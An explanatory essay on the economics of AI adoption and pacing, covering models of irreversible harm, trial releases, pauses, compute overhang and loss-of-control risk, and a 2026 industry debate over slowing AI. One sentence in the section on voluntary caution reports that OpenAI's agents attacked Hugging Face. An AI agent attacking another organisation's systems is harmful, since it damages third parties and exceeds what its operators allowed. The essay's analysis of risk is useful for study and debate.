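The first draft also required companies to tell people when they were dealing with a chatbot, and to label deepfakes. These rules needed hardly any more thought, yet they did not take effect until August 2026, more than five years later. The EU had good reason to wait before regulating general-purpose models, because in 2021 it did not understand them well enough to know what to require. It had much less reason to delay the simple rules until the harder ones were ready.

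## Does faster development worsen the balance between benefits and risks?

Lawmakers must choose between acting early and waiting to learn more, and they face the same choice about adopting AI. A country that adopts AI quickly gets the benefits sooner, but it may discover a serious harm only after the technology is in wide use. Since 2023 several economists have modeled this trade-off. Their answers differ mainly because they disagree about whether people can stop using AI after discovering harm, and whether people learn of harm by waiting or by using AI.

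### The case for slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one. The new technology improves faster but may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. After a disaster, some sectors cannot switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up language models even after learning that they harm pupils.

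Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will come, but each year without one makes it less likely. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn at the same rate however many sectors use the new technology. A sector should then switch only if its yearly damage after a disaster would be below a threshold L:

(L − α) / (ρ − gN) = (α − e^(−q)) / (μλη) − e^(−q) / (ρ − gO)

- α is a sector's yearly output with the new technology, per unit of that technology's quality. L uses the same units.
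- q is the logarithm of the new technology's quality divided by the old one's, so e^(−q) is the old quality as a share of the new.
- μ is the current probability that there will ever be a disaster.
- λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if there is going to be one.
- η is the probability that a sector cannot switch back.
- ρ is the yearly discount rate, which measures how much less society values output that comes a year later.
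- gN and gO are the yearly growth rates of the new and the old technology. Both must be below ρ.

If α = 1, e^(−q) = 0.8, μ = 0.1, λ = 0.1, η = 0.5, ρ = 5% and gO = 1%, switching gains a sector 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 a year. The yearly risk of getting trapped in a disaster is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005, so the switch is worthwhile if the loss from getting trapped would be less than 0.2 / 0.005 = 40. The trapped sector would lose the old technology's future output, which is worth 0.8 / (0.05 − 0.01) = 20. The switch is therefore worthwhile if the damage would exceed the value of what the sector still produces by less than 20.

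This excess damage starts at L − 1 a year and grows along with the new technology. Its total value today is (L − 1) / (0.05 − gN), so

L = 1 + 20 × (0.05 − gN)

Raising the new technology's growth rate from 3% to 4% a year lowers the threshold from 1.4 to 1.2. If damages are spread evenly from 1 to 3 across sectors, adoption falls from 20% of sectors to 10%.

Faster growth lowers adoption because harmful uses improve as quickly as useful ones. One unit of excess damage a year adds up to 50 at 3% growth and 100 at 4%, while the gain from switching today is 0.2 in both cases. A short delay also matters less when a technology grows quickly, because most of its benefits come far in the future.

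This comparison holds the quality gap and the belief about disaster fixed. Over time, faster growth also widens the quality gap, which favours adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman show that this second effect can outweigh the first only in the early years. If the example continues for five years without a disaster, μ falls to 6.3%, and the best level of adoption rises to 69% of sectors at 3% growth and 41% at 4%.

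In the paper's numerical example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. The difference is so large partly because the example uses a 4% discount rate. Raising growth from 2.6% to 3.8% shrinks the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate (ρ − gN) from 1.4 percentage points to 0.2, which makes permanent damage seven times as costly. The finding that faster growth calls for slower adoption is more believable than the number of years, but it depends on damage being at least as large as the sector's output. When damage is smaller, faster growth can justify more adoption, so the argument suits catastrophes better than ordinary faults.

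#### Why companies would adopt too soon

A company usually bears only part of the damage it causes. Suppose that a disaster in one sector would do damage of 2, of which companies would bear 1.3. At 3% growth the threshold is 1.4, so they would switch although society would want them to wait. A yearly tax could correct this by charging them for the damage they ignore:

0.005 × (2 − 1.3) / (0.05 − 0.03) = 0.175

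That is 17.5% of what the sector produces with the new technology. The right tax differs from sector to sector, and governments rarely know enough to set it. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a cruder rule of banning the new technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk of disaster has fallen.

They take the speed of development as given and model how fast people should adopt the results. Their model therefore supports slower adoption of a rapidly improving technology more directly than it supports slower research.

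### Learning about harm by using AI

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, presents a model in which people discover harm only by using AI, and more use makes discovery more likely. He objects to the idea that knowledge of harm arrives with time alone.

The model has two periods. Full use of AI brings a benefit b in each, and if AI is harmful it also does damage d, which is larger than b. AI is harmful with probability μ. The discount factor δ is the value today of a benefit of 1 in the second period. If people use AI fully in the first period, they learn for certain whether it is harmful.

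#### If people can stop

Suppose that adoption is reversible. Full use in the first period brings b − μd on average. In the second period, people stop using AI if it is harmful and get b if it is safe. The total is

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

This is positive when

μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, the limit is 1.9 / 4.9, or 39%. (The manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, which does not follow from this total.) If the chance of harm is 30%, society should expect to lose 0.2 in the first period, but it also gains a 70% chance of a safe technology in the second, worth 0.63.

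Without learning, each period can be judged separately, and full adoption is worthwhile only if b > μd, which puts the limit at 25%. Learning by use therefore justifies adopting a technology that looks harmful on balance, the opposite of what Acemoglu and Lensman advise.

#### If people cannot stop

Now suppose that people are stuck with whatever they adopt. Consider the last small part of the economy to switch. Per unit of adoption, it gains b − μd in the first period. If AI is safe, it would have switched in the second period anyway. If AI is harmful, it is stuck with a loss of d − b. Full adoption is right only if

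b − μd − δμ(d − b) ≥ 0

which gives

μ ≤ b / (d + δ(d − b))

With the same figures, the limit is 1 / 6.7, or 15%. The limit therefore varies between 15% and 39% depending on whether people can reverse adoption, even though AI's benefits and dangers are the same in both cases.

When the chance of harm is above 15%, the best choice is partial adoption. Under Gans' assumptions, that means about 69% of full use when the chance is 20%. At 28%, AI looks harmful on balance, and nobody should adopt it if people can't learn from using it. If they can, about 42% of full use is still worthwhile, because good news would make it safe to adopt the rest.

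#### Which kind of learning fits AI?

Gans expects testing before release to work well for medicines, buildings and other physical products, which behave in a test much as they do in use. It works less well when harm depends on how people respond. A short trial in a school might show that a chatbot makes homework harder to mark, but not how it affects students' learning over several years.

Before 2023, developers could have found some risks through testing, but they learned about others by deploying their systems. Uber could have used a simulation to see what its software did when someone crossed the road away from a crosswalk. OpenAI learned much about how people misused GPT-3 by offering it to customers.

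Even so, Gans is too optimistic in assuming that full use will certainly reveal harm. People learn little from fast adoption if nobody measures the results. The health-care algorithm that favoured white patients affected millions of people before outside researchers obtained the records that exposed it. If full use reveals harm only one time in five, the limit for reversible adoption falls from 39% to 27%, close to the limit without learning.

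### Trial releases

A trial release has some of the benefits of both waiting and use. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study a developer that can first release its system to a limited number of people. A regulator then decides whether to allow a release to everyone or make the developer withdraw the system.

A larger trial is more likely to reveal harm, but it also exposes more people. Suppose that κ users would reveal the harm for certain, and that a smaller number n would reveal it with probability (n/κ)^a, where a is below 1. For a population of N, the best size is

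n = κ × (a × Λ × N/κ)^(1/(1 − a))

up to a maximum of κ. Here Λ is the expected later value of the information for each member of the population, divided by the expected net harm to each trial user now.

With a population of one million, κ = 100,000, a = 0.5 and Λ = 0.1, the best trial has 25,000 users and a 50% chance of revealing the harm. If the net harm to each user doubles, Λ halves, and the best trial has only 6,250 users and a 25% chance of revealing the harm. The best trial is therefore much smaller for a more dangerous system, even though a smaller trial is less likely to reveal the harm.

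#### Why liability is not enough

If developers and the public agreed about the risks, making developers pay for all the harm they cause would work as well as a trial with an approval step. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are more optimistic than the public. Suppose a product earns 5 per user and the regulator expects harm of 10, but the developer expects only 2. Even with full liability, the developer expects a profit of 3 and releases the product.

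A tax set in advance could correct for this optimism, but only if the regulator knew what the developer believed. More optimistic developers would owe more, so each would have a reason to hide its optimism. A limit on the number of users avoids this problem because it does not depend on the developer's beliefs. The regulator would still need a good estimate of the harm, which may be the hardest part.

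Guerreiro and colleagues compare this arrangement to Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. Copilot's technical preview in 2021 was similar, although GitHub alone decided when to end it.

#### A withdrawn demo and published weights

A trial is useful only if someone can act on its results. When a release is irreversible, Guerreiro and colleagues find that the regulator should simply allow or forbid it. This helps explain why Galactica, whose demonstration Meta could close, posed a different problem from Stable Diffusion, whose weights Stability AI could not recall.

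Gans' figures show what a developer gives up by publishing weights at once. If the chance of harm is 20%, immediate publication brings 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 in each period, or

0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.38

If the developer instead runs the model on its own computers for the first period, and publishes the weights only if no harm appears, the total is

0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.92

Hosting the model before releasing its weights is worth more than twice as much as releasing them immediately, because the developer can still decide not to release them. This figure overstates the advantage, since outsiders cannot freely adapt a hosted model. A hosted trial can also miss harm that begins only when users remove the filters.

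Stability AI sensibly began with a hosted test, but the company gave researchers little time to look for harm that it could never undo.

Withdrawing a system also doesn't reverse the harm it has already done. Uber suspended its road tests after one of its self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg, but the suspension could not undo her death. Developers should count such harm against the trial, and a company whose failures can kill people has good reason to learn all it can in simulation first.

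### Growth against extinction

The largest possible irreversible harm is human extinction. In 2023, the economist Charles Jones modelled a case in which AI raises economic growth but has a small chance of killing everyone. According to Acemoglu and Lensman, whether people should use AI in his model depends heavily on how risk-averse they are and on whether there is a limit to how much income can improve life.

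A simple example with invented figures shows why the upper limit matters. Let a year of life at today's income be worth 5 and extinction be worth 0. If income is c times today's, a year of life is worth either

5 + ln c, which has no upper limit, or

6 − 1/c, which never reaches 6

If AI would either multiply everyone's income by ten or kill everyone, the gamble is worthwhile up to a 32% chance of extinction under the first formula and 15% under the second. With a thousandfold increase in income, the limits rise to 58% and 17%. Under the second formula, no increase in income could justify a risk above one in six.

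Even people who would accept the gamble should accept some delay if the extra time reduces the risk enough. Suppose the risk is 5%, the median answer in the 2022 survey of AI researchers, and society discounts the future at 2% a year. A year's delay then reduces the expected gain by about 2%, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.5 percentage points under the first formula, or 0.2 under the second.

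### Does extra time make AI safer?

In the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), slower development reduces the total danger of losing control of AI only if safety research makes good use of the extra time. (Li Gan, of Texas A&M University, is a different economist from Joshua Gans.) The model divides this danger into two parts. One comes from having a powerful AI system and grows every month. The other comes from building a stronger system and depends on how far its abilities advance. A slower pace spreads the same advance over more months, which increases the first danger and leaves the second unchanged.

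If development later resumes along the same path, the value of a short pause, per month, is

mA − w

where m is the fraction of later danger that a month of safety research removes, A is all the danger still ahead, and w is the danger of keeping the current model for another month. Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H).

His main scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends 18 months later, when it dominates top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, A is 1.386 at the start, equivalent to a 75% chance of catastrophe. With m = 0.086 and w = 0.002, a month's pause is worth about 0.117 and lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 72%. By month 16, a pause has negative value because the current model is already dangerous and little future danger remains for new knowledge to reduce. If safety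 research achieves nothing, m is zero and a pause of this kind only adds risk.

These figures are illustrative, not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and notes that the median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are far lower. He chose m to fit the group's judgement that outside checks on companies could cut the risk to 40%. Nobody has measured m for real safety research. The scenario therefore shows how productive safety research would have to be for a slowdown to work, but not that a slowdown would work.

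#### Two promises that may conflict

People who want to slow AI down often promise both to keep the risk low and to avoid falling far behind a rival. Gan tests whether a regulator could do both. In his scenario, the danger from the final model would be 57 times the permitted level without safety research. Reducing it to that level requires 5.8 halvings, each taking at least 2.9 months, or about 17 months in all. If no stage of development may be more than 12 months late, 30 months are available.

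Keeping both promises is therefore impossible if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed. The best plan that Gan tests for weak safety research works when that research is 69% as productive as assumed. The developer works only on safety for the first 12 months, then resumes development at its old pace while still putting most of its compute into safety. The plan cuts the risk from 75% to 8%, but customers get no service for 30 months. Over five years, they lose 13% of the value they would have had at full speed.

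#### When should a pause begin?

If early safety research keeps its value, a 12-month pause works best at the start of Gan's scenario. The best time moves to month nine if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half the early knowledge goes out of date. Even then, waiting lowers the risk only from 30% to 27%.

Some early safety research was still useful years later. For example, OpenAI suggested training on human feedback in 2016 and later used it for ChatGPT. The evidence supports earlier investment in safety research more strongly than a general slowdown in 2016, when most AI systems could do little damage on their own.

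### Would a pause lead to a larger jump?

A common objection to pausing is that chips keep improving and accumulating, so developers can make a larger jump when the pause ends. If available compute doubles every six months, it quadruples during a one-year pause. Developers might then skip an intermediate model whose faults would have helped them anticipate problems in the next one. Gan reports that Nick Bostrom, who co-developed the race model, and the AI Futures Project have both warned about this build-up, known as a compute overhang.

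Gan calculates that even if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points, because the developer then has more compute and spends less time at each dangerous stage. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk. However, Gan assumes that the danger of an advance does not depend on its speed. People who worry about an overhang believe that a sudden advance is more dangerous than a gradual one, so his calculation does not refute their view.

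The largest training runs hardly grew between 2018 and 2021, and then PaLM's run in 2022 was much larger. This shows that a jump can follow a lull, but it is weak evidence about a deliberate pause, because nobody had stopped large training runs. The jump after a deliberate pause could also be smaller, since a pause might reduce orders for chips and governments could raise a limit gradually instead of lifting it all at once.

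### Speeding up protection first

Another response is to change the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom called this differential technological development, which means speeding up technologies that protect people and slowing down those that endanger them. A society can speed up the protective technologies without slowing down the dangerous ones. For example, it could develop a vaccine before making it easier to engineer viruses, or software that finds security holes before software that exploits them.

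Gans' model shows how valuable such protection could be. The table gives the highest chance of harm at which full adoption is right, before and after protection cuts the damage from 4 to 2.

| Situation | Damage of 4 | Damage of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People learn by use and can stop | 39% | 66% |
| People learn nothing | 25% | 50% |
| People learn by use but cannot stop | 15% | 34% |

Halving the damage more than doubles the limit when adoption is irreversible. Protection also lets people adopt AI sooner, so those who want AI's benefits quickly have a reason to pay for protection.

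Gans gives the example of AI that forges historical documents. A library could record today's documents with time stamps that nobody can alter, so that a forger could not later pass off a new document as an old one, but it has to do this before convincing forgeries become common. He also suggests paying for research into AI designs that the market neglects, so that society has an alternative if the main design proves harmful. Nuclear power, for example, lacked good alternatives because military needs had shaped the early choice of reactors.

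This approach might have required few extra resources before 2023. Safety was such a small share of AI research that doubling it would have taken only another 2% of the field's effort. In Gan's model, a developer can also move compute from serving customers to safety research without slowing development. If the research achieves nothing, customers lose some service but the risk does not rise.

Protective work is hard to separate from dangerous work. For example, InstructGPT's tendency to follow instructions made it safer in some ways but potentially easier to misuse. Software that finds security holes helps attackers as well as defenders. Funding more safety research is therefore easier than ensuring that it speeds up only protection.

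### The dispute of 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow improvements in AI when safety measures could not keep up. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, he had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023 because models then could not act coherently on their own or carry out serious cyberattacks. He now argued that an extra year or two before AI reached "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk.

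NDTV's *What Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk Have Said About AI 'Doom'* quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk in support. Others disagreed for various reasons. The last column of the table lists the assumption each argument depends on, whether or not its supporters state it.

| Position | Supporters | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down and use the time for safety work | Amodei, Altman, Musk | Safety research can turn extra time into much lower risk |
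| Let each company decide | Mark Zuckerberg of Meta | Companies bear enough of the harm to be careful |
| Keep the American lead | President Donald Trump | Losing the lead to China is worse than the risk from speed |
| Stop building more powerful AI | David Krueger, University of Montreal | No available safeguards would make further advances acceptable |

#### Is the extra time useful?

Amodei's change of mind is consistent with Gan's formula. A slowdown is worth more if stronger models have made safety research more productive, as Amodei believes, and if more of the danger lies ahead. But his view of safety research is a belief rather than a measurement, and if he is wrong, a slower pace could mean losing years of benefits while reducing the risk very little.

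Critics also suspected a commercial motive. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reports that some executives and investors thought the warnings could lead to rules that protect the largest companies from smaller rivals. At the time, Anthropic was preparing for a possible initial public offering. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported a deliberate pace but did not want a handful of companies to control oversight.

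These are good reasons to have outsiders check the companies' claims, but they do not make the claims false. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei published a second essay on 30 November and revealed a delay in Anthropic's own training. A company gives something up when it delays training, so a delay is better evidence of sincerity than an essay, but it does not show that the extra time made the model safer.

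#### Will companies be careful by themselves?

Zuckerberg argued that companies already have strong reasons to make their systems safe. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns without demanding that its rivals do the same. This is a fair example of voluntary caution, and OpenAI has also held back products.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, though, companies make the right choice only if they bear all the damage they cause. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, much of the harm fell on another company. No company could pay for a catastrophe, so Zuckerberg's argument is weakest for the risks that worry Amodei most. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, even a company that expects to pay for every harm will move too fast if it underestimates the danger.

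#### Will rivals slow down too?

Trump prioritized competition with China over new restrictions and called the fear that AI could take over the world a "hoax". China dismissed the American proposals as a "Cold War tactic", a phrase in the title of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading country whose rival is six months behind. If development at full speed would take 18 months and both countries pause for 24 months, the chance of a global catastrophe is 6.7%. If only the leader pauses, it can do so for 12 months before the rival overtakes it, and the chance is 29%. If development would take 36 months, the chance is 26% when both pause and 49% when only the leader does.

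Part of the difference comes from comparing a long pause with a short one, and the probabilities depend on assumed levels of danger. The comparison still supports one part of Trump's argument, because a country gains much less from slowing down alone. It would also give him a reason to seek an agreement with China if he took the danger seriously. Arguing against any slowdown also requires assuming that the danger is small or that no agreement would hold.

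#### Why not stop altogether?

Krueger thinks regulation is not enough and wants an immediate, indefinite and international halt to frontier development. A permanent halt would avoid the danger of stronger models even if safety research achieved nothing, so his position does not depend on the number Gan cannot measure. It would also give up any benefits those models could bring to medicine and incomes. In the example with a tenfold rise in income, a permanent halt makes sense only if the risk of extinction would stay above 15% or 32%, depending on how much people value great wealth. Someone who puts the risk at 5% could still support a long delay, but would need another reason to support a permanent halt.
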